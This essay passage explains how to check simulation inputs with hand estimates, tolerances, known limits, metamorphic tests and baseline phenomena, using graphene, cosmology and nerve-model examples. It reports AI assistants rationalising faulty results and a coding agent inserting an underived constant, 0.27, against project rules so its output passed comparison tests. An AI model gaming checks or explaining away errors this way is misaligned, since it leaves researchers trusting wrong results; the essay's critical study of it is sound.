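For a reaction on a surface, the Damköhler number is kd/D, where k is the rate constant, d the tube's width and D the diffusivity. In the GPT models, dividing the rate of carbon deposition by the methane concentration gives a k of about 0.0014 m/s. With a methane diffusivity of 0.24 m²/s, the Damköhler number is about 0.00015, so methane arrives far faster than the copper uses it. Handbooks usually list diffusivities at atmospheric pressure, where methane's is about 0.00002 m²/s at room temperature. A user who entered that value would get a Damköhler number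 of about 2, and the simulation would wrongly show methane running short near the copper.

A low Damköhler number can also make a faulty result look reasonable. In one GPT run, a mistake in the density formula reduced the reaction almost to zero, and the methane level was the same at the outlet as at the inlet. GPT attributed the unchanged level to slow reaction kinetics. It couldn't have distinguished the two explanations by the methane level, which varies by less than 0.01 percent even in the finished model. The methane level's logarithmic sensitivity to the rate constant is close to zero.

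Claude used the same argument to defend a simulation in which graphene covered 98.5 percent of the copper within half a second. But the Damköhler number only compares the rates of reaction and transport, so the time the carbon takes to cover the surface has to be estimated separately.

### Setting a tolerance

The time graphene takes to cover the copper is roughly Γ/J, where Γ is the amount of carbon in a complete layer of graphene (6.3 × 10⁻⁵ moles per square metre) and J is the rate at which carbon arrives. In the GPT models, J is 7.13 × 10⁻⁸ moles per square metre per second, so the covering time is about 880 seconds. Chiang and He recommend calculating this time independently and investigating any simulation that covers the copper more than ten times faster.

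The Claude model's rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms of methane per square metre per second. Dividing by methane's molar mass of 0.016 kilograms per mole gives 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ moles per square metre per second, which is almost ten times the GPT rate and gives a covering time of 91 seconds. Both models had passed every test, and the difference is easy to miss because the published table lists one rate in moles and the other in kilograms. The Claude model's coverage equation implies a third time, about 1,740 seconds. There may be a good reason for this, such as an extra factor for how readily carbon sticks, but someone should check.

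These estimates span a factor of 19, but they are good enough to rule out the half-second result, which is about 180 times faster than the shortest estimate. They are too coarse to show which of the two finished models is more accurate.

A modeller can work out the tolerance of an estimate before comparing it with anything. Suppose the estimate multiplies several inputs together, each raised to a power Sᵢ and each known to within a factor fᵢ. If their errors are independent, the whole estimate is good to within a factor u, where

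ln u = √[(S₁ ln f₁)² + (S₂ ln f₂)² + …]

The formula uses logarithms because factors multiply. Overestimating by a factor of two and underestimating by a factor of two are equally large errors on a logarithmic scale, but not on a linear one.

For the inlet velocity, the largest uncertainty may be the meaning of "standard". NIST warns that the flow unit is sometimes defined at a temperature other than 0 °C, and a reference temperature of 25 °C would lower the answer by 8 percent. Suppose the pressure is accurate to 5 percent and the temperature and diameter to 2 percent each. The diameter's error counts double because the area depends on the diameter squared, so the combined tolerance is about 11 percent, small enough that the fourfold error is easy to see.

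A reaction rate is much less certain. If the pre-exponential factor is known to within a factor of 3 and the activation energy to within 10 percent, the uncertainty in the activation energy alone changes the rate at 1,273 kelvin by a factor of 1.9. The combined tolerance is a factor of 3.6. If each range has about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value, so does the combined range. Squaring the combined factor widens the tolerance to a factor of 13, for about 95 percent confidence. This estimate can reveal a hundredfold error but can't confirm or rule out a tenfold one.

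When an estimate is too coarse, improving its least certain input helps most. Knowing the activation energy exactly would reduce the tolerance only from a factor of 3.6 to 3, while knowing the pre-exponential factor to within a factor of 1.5 would reduce it to 2.1.

The formula also shows why long chains of rough guesses work better than one might expect. If ten inputs are each good to a factor of two, the answer could at worst be off by a factor of 1,024. But if the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined tolerance is a factor of about 9. This calculation underestimates the error if several inputs share a mistake, for instance because they came from the same table and its heading was misread.

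### Prior predictive checks

An estimate usually starts from one value for each input, but a modeller may know only a range. Bayesian statisticians have a check for this situation. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that describes what the modeller believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the data. A prior predictive check has three steps:

1. Draw a value for every input from its prior.
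2. Run the model with those values and record the output.
3. Repeat many times, and ask whether the outputs are physically possible.

Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, demonstrate the check on air pollution. They wanted to estimate the concentration of fine particles around the world, but had only 2,980 ground monitors, with very few in Africa and central Asia. Satellites cover the whole planet but measure less accurately. The model therefore used the monitors to correct the satellite estimates. Leaving out differences between regions, it is

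log(concentration) = a + b × log(satellite estimate)

If the satellites were perfect, a would be 0 and b would be 1.

Modellers who don't want to influence the result often choose very wide priors, which they call vague. Gabry and colleagues first gave a and b an average of 0 and a variance of 100, or a standard deviation of 10, and the simulated pollution was impossible. For a city with a satellite estimate of 20 micrograms per cubic metre, a slope b of 10 raises 20 to the tenth power, even though that slope is only one standard deviation from the average. The result is about 10¹³ micrograms, or 10 tonnes, of dust in every cubic metre of air, which is denser than solid copper.

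They then centred a on 0 and b on 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and narrowed the priors for regional differences as well. The simulated values were much more plausible, though some still exceeded 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre, which is very high for outdoor air. Gabry and colleagues consider this acceptable because they think a good prior should leave some room for extreme but plausible data and none for impossible data.

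The same method works for physical simulations. An ordinary range check tests each input separately, whereas a prior predictive check also tests their combined effect. Gabry and colleagues recommend it partly because changing one parameter while holding the others fixed can be misleading.

For a 10-centimetre bar of an unspecified solid, a sensible range for the diffusivity is 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ m²/s, which gives decay times between 1 second and about 3 hours. If someone enters the range in square millimetres per second, as 0.1 to 1,000, in code that expects m²/s, the decay times run from 1 microsecond to 10 milliseconds. With diffusivities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about a third of the runs would even out in less than about 20 microseconds, the time sound takes to cross a metal bar of this length. The other runs would also be wrong, but a modeller would need a better reference than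 the sound-crossing time to notice.

Säilynoja and Martin (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, likewise suggest comparing the simulated values with reference values based on knowledge of the field. Without them, the check produces only a wide collection of outputs. The check also can't catch a single wrong input that is within a reasonable range and produces a possible result. Large simulations may be too slow to run hundreds of times, but a modeller can often use a coarse grid or the hand formula instead.

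### Anchoring on the expected answer

A common objection to hand estimates is that experts anchor on the answer they expect. An engineer who has already seen the simulation's output may choose rough values that reproduce it, or stop checking as soon as the estimate agrees with it. The best protection is to write down the estimate and its tolerance before the run, or to ask a colleague who has not seen the output. Even a test fixed in advance doesn't help if it leaves out the quantity that is wrong. The graphene study's test, for example, left out the inlet velocity.

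Asking an AI model for the same estimate several times is a poor substitute for getting an independent estimate. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. A single answer was off by more than a factor of 100 on 30 to 63 percent of the questions, depending on the model. Averaging the answers of 30 copies of a model reduced the typical error by only 1.7 percent. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by at least 74 percent.

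Copies of the same model made nearly the same mistake each time. Different models also tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction, and all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. When copies revised their answers after seeing one another's, their disagreement fell by 93 percent, but the error they shared hardly changed. Close agreement between such estimates is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

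These were small models answering questions from general knowledge. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that the strongest models solve well-defined physics problems with near-perfect accuracy. Physicists who audited the benchmarks traced many apparent failures to faulty questions and grading. Correcting these faults on one benchmark raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 61 to 87 percent. A current model can therefore reliably do a calculation like the one for the inlet velocity if given the temperature, pressure and tube width. The modeller should take those values from their sources and ask to see the working, because a correct calculation using the furnace temperature still gives 14.6.

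### Where hand estimates fail

Hand estimates are least reliable when a small change in an input causes a large change in behaviour. One example is a sphere of chemicals that release heat as they react. The heat speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat. If the sphere is small, the heat escapes and the temperature settles slightly above that of the surroundings, but if it is too large, the temperature keeps rising until the sphere explodes.

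Suppose the surroundings are at 500 kelvin and the activation energy is 150 kilojoules per mole. Just above the critical size, the real sphere explodes, but an estimate that assumes a constant reaction rate predicts a temperature rise of about 8 kelvin. More accurate inputs would not fix the estimate, because it leaves out the feedback between temperature and reaction rate.

A modeller can instead estimate how close the system is to the threshold. Combustion engineers use the Frank-Kamenetskii parameter, a dimensionless measure of the heat released relative to the heat that escapes. A sphere explodes if the parameter exceeds about 3.3. The parameter is proportional to the reaction rate, so a tenfold error in the rate changes it tenfold. If a hand estimate accurate to within a factor of 3 gives 0.03 but the simulation explodes, at least one input is probably wrong by a large factor. If the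 estimate is 2 with the same tolerance, the sphere could explode or remain stable, and the modeller needs a more accurate reference.

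## Comparing with known limits and reference codes

A hand estimate may be off by a factor of two or more, but some special cases of a problem, called known limits, have an exact answer. Examples include a reactor with the reaction switched off and steady flow through a long, straight pipe. If the simulation of such a case differs from the exact answer by more than its numerical error, something is wrong.

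Comparing a simulation with a known limit can expose a wrong input only if the limiting solution depends on that input and the modeller calculates that solution from values looked up separately. If a test script reads the viscosity from the simulation's own input file, its result will match the simulation's even when the viscosity is wrong, just as the manufactured solutions matched for any diffusivity.

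### Which limits test which inputs

Suppose a modeller simulates water moving at an average of 0.1 metres per second through a tube with a radius of 1 millimetre. The water carries a dye that slowly breaks down. The simulation has six physical inputs: the average speed U, the radius R, the water's viscosity μ and density ρ, the dye's diffusivity D, and the rate constant k for the dye's breakdown. The table shows which of them affect the answer in five known limits.

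| Limit | Known answer | U | R | μ | ρ | D | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | The dye level is the same at both ends | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Steady flow, shape | The centreline speed is twice the average | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Steady flow, pressure | The pressure falls by 8μU/R² per metre | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Still water, no reaction | A thin band of dye spreads to a width of √(2Dt) | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
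| Still water, uniform dye | Half the dye is gone after 0.69/k | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Tested at least once? | | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two limits are good tests of the code, but they don't test any of the six values. Setting the rate constant to zero shows that the program can switch the reaction off, but not whether the usual value is right, because the run no longer uses that value.

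The pressure limit is much more informative. Water's viscosity is about 0.001 Pa·s, so the pressure should fall by 800 pascals per metre. A user who enters 1, the value in millipascal-seconds, gets 800,000 pascals per metre. However, the test checks only the combination μU/R², so a viscosity a hundred times too high would pass if the radius were also ten times too large.

None of the five limits tests the density. In steady flow through a straight tube, no part of the water speeds up or slows down, so its inertia has no effect. A user could enter the density as 1 (in grams per cubic centimetre) instead of 1,000 (in kilograms per cubic metre), and all five tests would still pass. The error is harmless if the real flow is also steady, but not if it pulses like blood in an artery.

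To fill the gap, the modeller needs a case in which inertia matters. If a pump suddenly applies a constant pressure to still water, the flow approaches its final speed over a characteristic time of

ρR² / (5.78 μ)

which is about 0.17 seconds for this tube. With the wrong density, it would be 0.17 milliseconds.

The graphene study shows what checking the zero-reaction limit can and cannot catch. With no reaction, methane should make up the same fraction of the gas everywhere in the reactor. Both AI assistants at first used a transport equation that ignored changes in gas density. One version produced a dip in methane of about 0.7 percent, centred on the copper, where a real reaction would also consume methane. In another, the methane fraction fell to 27 percent of its inlet value. Chiang and He recommend treating any difference above 0.01 percent between inlet and outlet as an error, whatever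 explanation the assistant offers. This check exposes the faulty equation, but it would pass with any deposition constant, including GPT's, which the newcomer later raised 53-fold.

### A ratio that does not depend on the speed

The second limit in the table is a popular test of flow solvers. In steady, smooth flow through a round pipe, the speed at a distance r from the centre is

u(r) = u_max (1 − r²/R²)

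where u_max is the speed at the centre. The average over the circular cross-section is u_max/2, so the centreline speed is exactly twice the average. Between two wide parallel plates, the profile across the gap is also a parabola, but the average is two-thirds of u_max and the ratio is 1.5. The pipe has the higher ratio because more of its cross-section lies near the wall, where the fluid is slow.

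Neither ratio depends on the speed. In a round pipe, an average speed of 3.45 metres per second gives a centreline speed of 6.9, and an average of 14.6 gives 29.2, so the ratio is 2 in both cases.

The third stage of the graphene study required the centreline speed to be twice the inlet speed, to within 1 percent. That ratio is the same at any inlet speed, so the check could not detect the fourfold error in the inlet velocity. The next two stages could not detect it either. The fourth required the gas to speed up in the furnace by the same factor as it expanded, about 4.2 at any inlet speed. The fifth tested conservation of mass and the zero-reaction limit. Only the first of the six stages required the simulation to match particular physical values, and these were the temperatures that the newcomer had supplied.

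The reference value of 2 also needs checking, although Chiang and He don't raise the question. They describe all their simulations as two-dimensional and Cartesian, so nothing varies in the third direction. This is the geometry of parallel plates, not a round pipe, so a correct simulation should give a ratio of 1.5 and miss the target by 25 percent. They also mention early attempts with a rotationally symmetric model, for which 2 is correct, and this may explain how a simulation passed.

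Comparing the speed itself would have been a better test. The flow-meter readings give an average inlet speed of 3.45 metres per second, so the centreline speed should be 5.2 metres per second between plates or 6.9 in a pipe. With the wrong inlet velocity, it would be 21.9 or 29.2. Even a modeller who used the wrong geometry for the reference would have found a simulated speed at least three times the reference value.

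### If one input doubles

Many simulations have no exact answer for any case close to the one of interest. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of knowing the correct output. *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), a technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, proposed a way to test programs without an oracle. The tester takes a test that has revealed no error, changes its input in a controlled way, and checks whether the output changes as it should. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) explains that this is practical because predicting how two outputs should be related is often easier than predicting either one.

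For the copper bar, doubling the diffusivity should halve the decay time, and doubling the length should quadruple it. A program that forgot to square the length would fail the second test. But a program with the diffusivity mistakenly entered as 111 m²/s still passes the first, because the decay time falls from 9.1 to 4.55 microseconds when the diffusivity doubles.

The starting value cancels out. If the decay time is t = Cαˢ, where C and S are constants, then

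t(2α) / t(α) = 2ˢ

which contains neither α nor C. The test therefore measures the logarithmic sensitivity S, which is −1 here, and tells the modeller nothing about the diffusivity. It would also miss a program that left out the factor of π².

An order-of-magnitude error can still show up if it moves the simulation into a regime where a different relation holds. In the water tube, the Reynolds number is 200 and the flow is smooth, so doubling the speed doubles the pressure drop. In turbulent flow, doubling the speed would raise the pressure drop about 3.4-fold. If a user enters a viscosity a hundred times too low, the Reynolds number becomes 20,000, and a program that models turbulence will fail the doubling test. The test would miss a viscosity five times too low, since the flow is still smooth at a Reynolds number of 1,000.

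For the same reason, a modeller has to check that a relation applies before treating a failed test as evidence of an error. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for this when testing neural networks that imitate flow solvers. The relation needs a physical or software basis, its assumptions must hold, and the boundary conditions must still fit after the test changes the input. The tolerance must also be larger than the numerical error of the measurement. For air over a wing, these conditions rule out a conservation rule that assumes constant density. The graphene assistants' first transport equation made the same assumption.

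Li and colleagues also planted ten faults in their test system. One relation was that renumbering the mesh points should not change the flow. The original network satisfied this relation almost perfectly, but checking it caught none of the faults, because none depended on the numbering. A wrong diffusivity passes the doubling test for much the same reason.

Choosing a metamorphic relation that matches the suspected fault helps, though perhaps less than one might hope. A related study, *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), scored sets of relations by the planted faults they detected in 12 scientific programs. The average score was 0.275 out of 1 when the relations and the faults concerned the same kind of property, and 0.061 when they did not. The programs were all under 2 kilobytes, so the figures may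 not carry over to large simulations.

### Physical validation in molecular dynamics

Molecular dynamics has a well-developed set of tests based on exact results from physics. *Testing for physical validity in molecular simulations* (Merz and Shirts, 2018) presents the three main tests and comes with a free Python library.

The time-step test uses a simulation that should conserve energy. The computed total energy fluctuates slightly because the program moves the atoms in finite time steps. With a suitable method, the fluctuations are proportional to the square of the time step, so halving the step should reduce them to a quarter of their size.

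The kinetic energy test applies to a simulation at constant temperature. If the atoms can move in N independent ways, their total kinetic energy should vary around an average of ½NkT with a standard deviation of √(N/2) kT, where kT is the thermal energy. The same rule applies to any part of the system, so a user can test a protein separately from the water around it.

The ensemble test compares two runs of the same system at slightly different temperatures. At temperature T, the probability of finding the system at energy E is

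P(E) = Ω(E) exp(−E/kT) / Z

where Ω(E) counts the arrangements with that energy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody knows Ω(E) for a realistic liquid, but it is the same in both runs and disappears when one probability is divided by the other. The logarithm of the ratio should then be a straight line in E, with a slope that depends only on the two temperatures.

Merz and Shirts used these tests to expose several poor choices that users commonly make. To save time, programs ignore forces between distant atoms. In a simulation of 1,000 argon atoms that cut the forces off abruptly at 1 nanometre, the energy fluctuations did not shrink when the time step was reduced. When the forces faded out smoothly, the fluctuations fell to a quarter each time the time step was halved, as they should.

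Another choice is the thermostat, the algorithm that holds the temperature steady. An older type called weak coupling kept 900 water molecules at the correct average of 300 kelvin, but the spread of their kinetic energy was right for about 220 kelvin. Checking only the average temperature would not have revealed this error. In the ensemble test, two runs 8 kelvin apart appeared to be between 12.3 and 16.6 kelvin apart.

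An average can also hide errors that cancel. In simulated alcohol vapours, two thermostats let energy leak between the motion of whole molecules and the vibrations inside them. The overall temperature was still 298 kelvin, but the calculated heat of vaporisation changed.

GROMACS, a widely used molecular dynamics program, adopted the tests in 2018, and Merz and Shirts say every major release since then has had to pass them. *Physical validation*, a page in GROMACS's developer manual, says the tests cover argon and water and can take several hours, so developers have to switch them on deliberately. Slides from a GROMACS (2024) workshop list long-running physical validation as something automated testing does not cover. GROMACS's *Validation* also says the developers have no set of tests that covers every combination of features. Users therefore need to run the tests on their own systems.

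Even then, many wrong inputs will pass:

| Input or setting | Example of a mistake | Do the tests expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Force cutoff | Forces stop abruptly at 1 nanometre | Yes |
| Thermostat | Weak coupling | Yes |
| Target temperature | 25 °C entered as 25 kelvin | Only if the tester supplies the temperature separately |
| Attraction between atoms | Ten times too weak | No |
| Atomic masses | Ten times too large | No |
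| Size of a fixed box | Ten times too wide | No |

The library needs the target temperature to calculate the expected energies. In a worked example in *physical_validation Documentation* (Merz and Shirts, 2024), 900 water molecules at 298.15 kelvin should have an average kinetic energy of 6,689 kilojoules per mole, and the simulation gives 6,688. If a user enters the Celsius value, 25, in both the simulation and the test, the water is at about a twelfth of the intended temperature, but the expected energy also falls, to 561, and the simulation matches it. If the user takes 298.15 from the specification for the test, the expected energy stays at 6,689 and the mismatch is obvious.

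A notebook from another program, torch-sim, uses both approaches. Its quick plot takes the temperature from the run's saved settings, so it would agree with a run at the wrong temperature. For the library's test, the developers enter 60 kelvin separately, which would expose the mistake.

An error in the attraction between atoms passes for a different reason. The attraction affects Ω(E), which cancels in the ensemble test, and the expected kinetic energy depends only on N and T. If the attraction were ten times too weak, argon could not form a liquid above about 15 kelvin, whereas real argon is liquid at 87 kelvin. The simulation would correctly describe a substance with the weaker attraction, but comparing its density with the measured value for argon would reveal the error.

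### A fitted constant in a cosmology code

A modeller can check a new program by comparing its output with that of an established program that solves the same problem. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a project that relied on this method. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised the AI coding agent Claude Code as it wrote CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The work took 57 sessions over 12 working days. The agent had to match the existing program CLASS-PT on nine power spectra, curves that show how strongly matter or galaxies clump together at each scale.

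Of 15 documented problems, the agent solved 10 without help, typically by comparing intermediate results with the reference until it found where they diverged. One problem was a grid with evenly spaced points where the reference used logarithmic spacing.

Another problem was an extra factor of h³ in several of the output functions. Distance units in cosmology often include h, as they did for the simulated box of galaxies, so a power spectrum, which has units of volume, changes by h³ when the units change. With h near 0.67, the extra factor made the results about 3.3 times too small. That is less than an order of magnitude, but a comparison of shapes would not reveal even a factor of a thousand, because multiplying a curve by a constant leaves its shape unchanged and its correlation with the original at exactly 1. Nguyen reports that shape comparisons did not reveal the error and that the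 physicist spotted the difference in size. The appendix instead lists the error among the problems the agent solved alone, so it is unclear who found it.

The longest delay came from a wrong assumption about the physics. The agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients, with errors of 8 to 86 percent in six of the spectra, and each change improved one spectrum while making another worse. Comparing with the reference values revealed the errors but not their cause. Nguyen then pointed out that a damping effect depends on the direction of observation, a dependence the code's structure could not represent. The agent rebuilt the calculation in one session, and the errors fell to between 1 and 2 percent.

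Two spectra still failed the 1 percent test. The agent multiplied one term by an adjustable constant, searched for the best value between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine spectra within the limit. It then saved this version as a finished fix. The project's written rules banned "fudge factors", but the agent treated the constant as an ordinary free parameter.

The constant 0.27 did not appear in CLASS-PT and had no derivation. When Nguyen asked what it stood for, the agent confirmed that it had no source. Setting it to zero pushed errors above 1 percent in spectra that should not have needed a correction, which suggested that the constant was masking a fault elsewhere. The proper fix took three lines of code, used no fitted constants, and replaced the faulty version within the hour.

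### Absolute values and several parameter points

Comparing absolute values would catch an error like the h³ factor. The test should calculate the difference between the two outputs in the same units, before any rescaling. If a plot is necessary, it should show both curves on the same numbered axes.

A fitted constant needs testing at several parameter points, because a value adjusted to match one case will often fail in another. The graphene study has two activation energies, 68.7 and 154 kilojoules per mole. If a modeller uses the lower value when the higher one is correct, then adjusts the pre-exponential factor until the rate is right at 1,273 kelvin, a test at that temperature will show no error, but the rate at 973 kelvin will be twelve times too high.

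Nguyen recommends this remedy and expects that the constant of 0.27 would have given wrong predictions for a universe with different properties. But the case offers only limited support for the remedy, because the project had included tests at several sets of cosmological parameters from the start, and Nguyen acknowledges that they were not what caught the constant. Nguyen also doesn't say how large the errors would have been. There is more direct evidence for asking where each constant comes from and trying it at zero. Nguyen proposes requiring both steps before the agent can save its work.

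This was one project with one supervisor, and the record of who solved each problem relies partly on the supervisor's memory. But the constant is a clear example of a number that passed every comparison with a trusted program even though it had no physical meaning.

### When two codes share an input

Comparing programs mainly tests the code. Merz and Shirts cite a study by Bonthuis and colleagues that ran the same water simulation in different molecular dynamics packages. All the packages used the same force cutoff, but only some showed a steady flow of water that should not have existed, so the researchers could trace the fault to how the packages implemented the cutoff.

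Comparing codes can't expose a wrong input that they share. If two correct heat solvers both receive a diffusivity of 111 m²/s for copper, both will give a decay time of 9.1 microseconds. Agreement to ten digits would not make the diffusivity any more likely to be right, and neither would adding a third program. Testing at several points doesn't help either if every point uses the same faulty input file.

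Whether a second program exposes a unit error depends on how it gets its inputs. Suppose it expects square millimetres per second. If the user types the same digits, 111, it gives the correct 9.1 seconds, and the millionfold disagreement between the programs exposes the error. If a script instead correctly converts 111 m²/s to 111,000,000 mm²/s, both programs give the same wrong answer.

The comparison is stronger if two people prepare the inputs separately, each from the original sources. The nuclear safety exercises worked roughly this way. Disagreements between teams were inconvenient for anyone who wanted a single prediction, but each one pointed to a choice or a number that someone could check. The comparison will still miss an error that both people copy from the same table, so they should use different sources where possible.

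## Reproducing a familiar phenomenon first

Laboratories that test blood for an infection usually include one sample known to contain it. If that sample comes back negative, something is wrong with the test, and the other results from the batch are unreliable. Biologists call this sample a positive control, and a simulation can have one too. Before asking a new question, the modeller runs the unmodified model on a case whose real behaviour is well established. The model should reproduce this behaviour, called the baseline phenomenon, with the right size and timing as well as the right shape.

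Checking a known limit often requires switching off part of the model, whereas a baseline run leaves everything on. Its input file is kept as close as possible to the new study's, so the run tests many of the values that the study will use. The timing of the run matters as well as its end state, because a wrong input can leave the end state intact. The graphene simulation that covered the copper about 200 times too fast still finished with nearly complete coverage.

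### A nerve that does not fire

Nerve cells signal with brief spikes of voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, explained these spikes with a set of equations for the giant nerve fibre of the squid. With today's sign convention, the voltage V across the fibre's membrane follows

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − V_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − V_K) − g_L (V − V_L)

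Here C is the capacitance, which sets how much charge it takes to change the voltage, and I is the current from an electrode. The other terms are the currents carried by sodium, potassium and a small leak of other ions. Each g is a conductance, and each current stops when V reaches the matching V_Na, V_K or V_L. The variables m, h and n act as gates that range from 0 (closed) to 1 (open) and change at rates that depend on the voltage.

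A small rise in voltage opens the m gates, and sodium flows in and raises the voltage further. Within a few milliseconds, the h gates shut off the sodium, the n gates let potassium out, and the voltage falls. With a capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre (µF/cm²), a shock that raises the voltage by 15 millivolts sets off a spike of about 100 millivolts. The spike lasts a few milliseconds at 6 °C, and Hodgkin and Huxley recorded very similar spikes in real fibres.

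Now suppose the user misreads the µ as an m and enters 1 millifarad, a thousand times too much. The passive time constant, C/g_L, describes how quickly the membrane would respond if only the leak were present. It rises from about 3 milliseconds to more than 3 seconds, and the spike disappears.

The reason is that too little charge enters the cell. In these equations, a membrane that starts at rest lets in at most about 2.5 microcoulombs of sodium charge per square centimetre before the h gates close. With the correct capacitance, a 100-millivolt spike needs only 0.1 microcoulombs per square centimetre. With the wrong capacitance it needs 100 microcoulombs, so the available charge would raise the voltage by only 2.5 millivolts. After that, the gates follow the slowly changing voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley point out that once the gates have settled, the net flow of ions opposes any rise in voltage,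 so a stimulus that builds up slowly enough never triggers a spike.

| | 1 µF/cm² (right) | 1,000 µF/cm² (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive time constant | 3.3 milliseconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Effect of a shock of 15 nanocoulombs per cm² | Voltage rises 15 millivolts | Voltage rises 0.015 millivolts |
| What follows if the voltage starts 15 millivolts above rest | A spike of about 100 millivolts | A slow return, with 5 millivolts left after almost half a second |
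| Resting voltage | Correct | Correct |
| Mismatch between the currents | Rounding error | Rounding error |

The currents balance in both columns because the program calculates dV/dt by dividing the net current by C. The resting voltage is right because C has no effect when the voltage is constant.

A user who sees no spike may well blame the stimulus and increase it. A current a thousand times stronger will drive the voltage up to 100 millivolts. When the current stops, the voltage takes about 70 milliseconds to fall to 25 millivolts. This could look like a spike on a plot without numbers, but a real spike falls that far within a few milliseconds.

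Hodgkin and Huxley also found a shortcut that puts the error in physical terms. Warming a nerve makes its gates faster, by a factor of

φ = 3^((T − 6.3)/10)

where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. They calculated spikes in a warm nerve by leaving the gates alone, multiplying the capacitance by φ and measuring time in units of 1/φ milliseconds. A capacitance a thousand times too large is therefore equivalent, apart from the time scale, to a nerve at 69 °C. Heat does block nerves. Ganguly, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *Thermal block of action potentials is primarily due to voltage-dependent potassium currents*, simulated a squid fibre with one part warmed and found that the potassium gates there open fast enough to cancel the arriving spike.

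### Choosing the phenomenon

A missing spike is hard to overlook, but the same check is poor at catching a smaller error in the capacitance. At 18.5 °C, φ is about 3.8, and Hodgkin and Huxley's model still produced a spike of roughly 90 millivolts. By the same shortcut, a capacitance almost four times too large would leave a spike of that height at 6 °C. Its falling phase would also have about the right duration, because warming shortened that phase by nearly a factor of φ. Someone who checked only the height and duration would probably accept the wrong capacitance.

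Spike height is a weak test of the capacitance because the sodium and potassium voltages set its upper and lower bounds, whatever the capacitance. Other features respond more to capacitance. *Responses in fast-spiking interneuron firing rates to parameter variations*, a study of nine nerve-cell models, reports that a higher capacitance broadened the spikes in all of them. The study's example, with the capacitance raised by half, also shows lower and less frequent spikes. The modeller should therefore start from the inputs that matter for the new question and look for a phenomenon that is sensitive to them, even if a less sensitive one is more familiar.

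The speed of the spike along the fibre is a good candidate for testing the fibre's dimensions. In Hodgkin and Huxley's model it is

θ = √(Ka / 2RC)

where a is the fibre's radius, R is the electrical resistivity of its interior and K is a rate that comes from solving the membrane equations. The logarithmic sensitivity is 1/2 for the radius and −1/2 for the resistivity, so a tenfold error in either changes the speed by a factor of 3.2. Laboratories can measure the speed to within a few percent, which makes that easy to see.

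The measurement also has to be independent of the inputs. If a modeller calculated the resistivity from the speed of the spike, reproducing that speed shows only that the algebra was right. The measurement must also come from comparable conditions. Hodgkin and Huxley cite one fibre that needed a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire and another that needed 8, but the first was warmer and had been stored for five hours.

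As with a hand estimate, the modeller should fix the acceptance range before the run. Hodgkin and Huxley's model gave a threshold of 6 millivolts, which they judged satisfactory beside the measured 8 after seeing both numbers. That was reasonable for a new theory but is risky for a routine check. *Improving treatment outcomes in Ghana with agent-based model*, a simulation of how people manage diabetes, used a more definite rule. The simulated rates of blood sugar control had to fall within the 95 percent confidence intervals reported in earlier studies, including a study of 1,226 patients. A confidence interval can be too strict, though, because it describes the uncertainty of an average and shrinks as a study grows. A useful but approximate model may therefore fail against a very large study.

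### Two wrong inputs that cancel

The main objection to baseline checks is that a modeller can adjust a model until the phenomenon appears. For example, in the equation for a spike travelling along a squid fibre, the radius a and the resistivity R appear only in the term a/2R.

Hodgkin and Huxley measured a radius of 0.0238 centimetres and a resistivity of 35.4 ohm-centimetres in one fibre. These values give a speed of 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. If a user enters the radius in millimetres, as 0.238, the simulated speed rises to 59 metres per second and the check fails. But if the user trusts the radius, regards the resistivity as uncertain and raises it to 354, the speed returns to 18.8. The two errors then cancel, so the simulated voltage is correct at every point and every moment, and no recording of the spike, however precise, can reveal either mistake.

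The mistakes affect the result again when the model is used to calculate a different quantity. The current along the inside of the fibre is proportional to a²/R, which is ten times too large. An engineer who used this model to design a nerve stimulator would conclude that the electrode has to deliver ten times the necessary current.

Partial cancellations are more common. Ganguly and colleagues use a standard relation between the resistivity, the capacitance and two features of a travelling spike:

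RC = a / (2τθ²)

where τ is the time constant of the spike's first, exponential rise. One of their simulated spikes had a τ of 180 microseconds and a speed of 11.3 metres per second in a fibre with a radius of 250 micrometres, which gives RC = 0.0054 seconds per metre. If the capacitance is 1 µF/cm², the resistivity must be 54 ohm-centimetres. Anyone who believed the capacitance was 10 would infer 5.4 from the same data. The height and shape of the whole spike might then expose the error, because the capacitance also affects the spike in other ways.

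Adjusting inputs to match observations is a legitimate method. *Patterns for parameters* (2007) calls it inverse modelling and explains that scientists generally have better data on how a system responds than on the processes behind the response. But it is a mistake to use the same observation both to set an input and to confirm it, as the coding agent in the cosmology project did with its fitted constant of 0.27.

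The best reply to the objection is to measure the inputs separately and keep some phenomena out of the fitting. Hodgkin and Huxley did both. They took the constants for the gates from experiments in which an amplifier held the voltage fixed, so no spike could occur, and made no adjustments afterwards. The equations then reproduced the spike, its speed and the short period after a spike when the nerve can't fire again. They even predicted that a nerve fires when a current that had been suppressing it stops.

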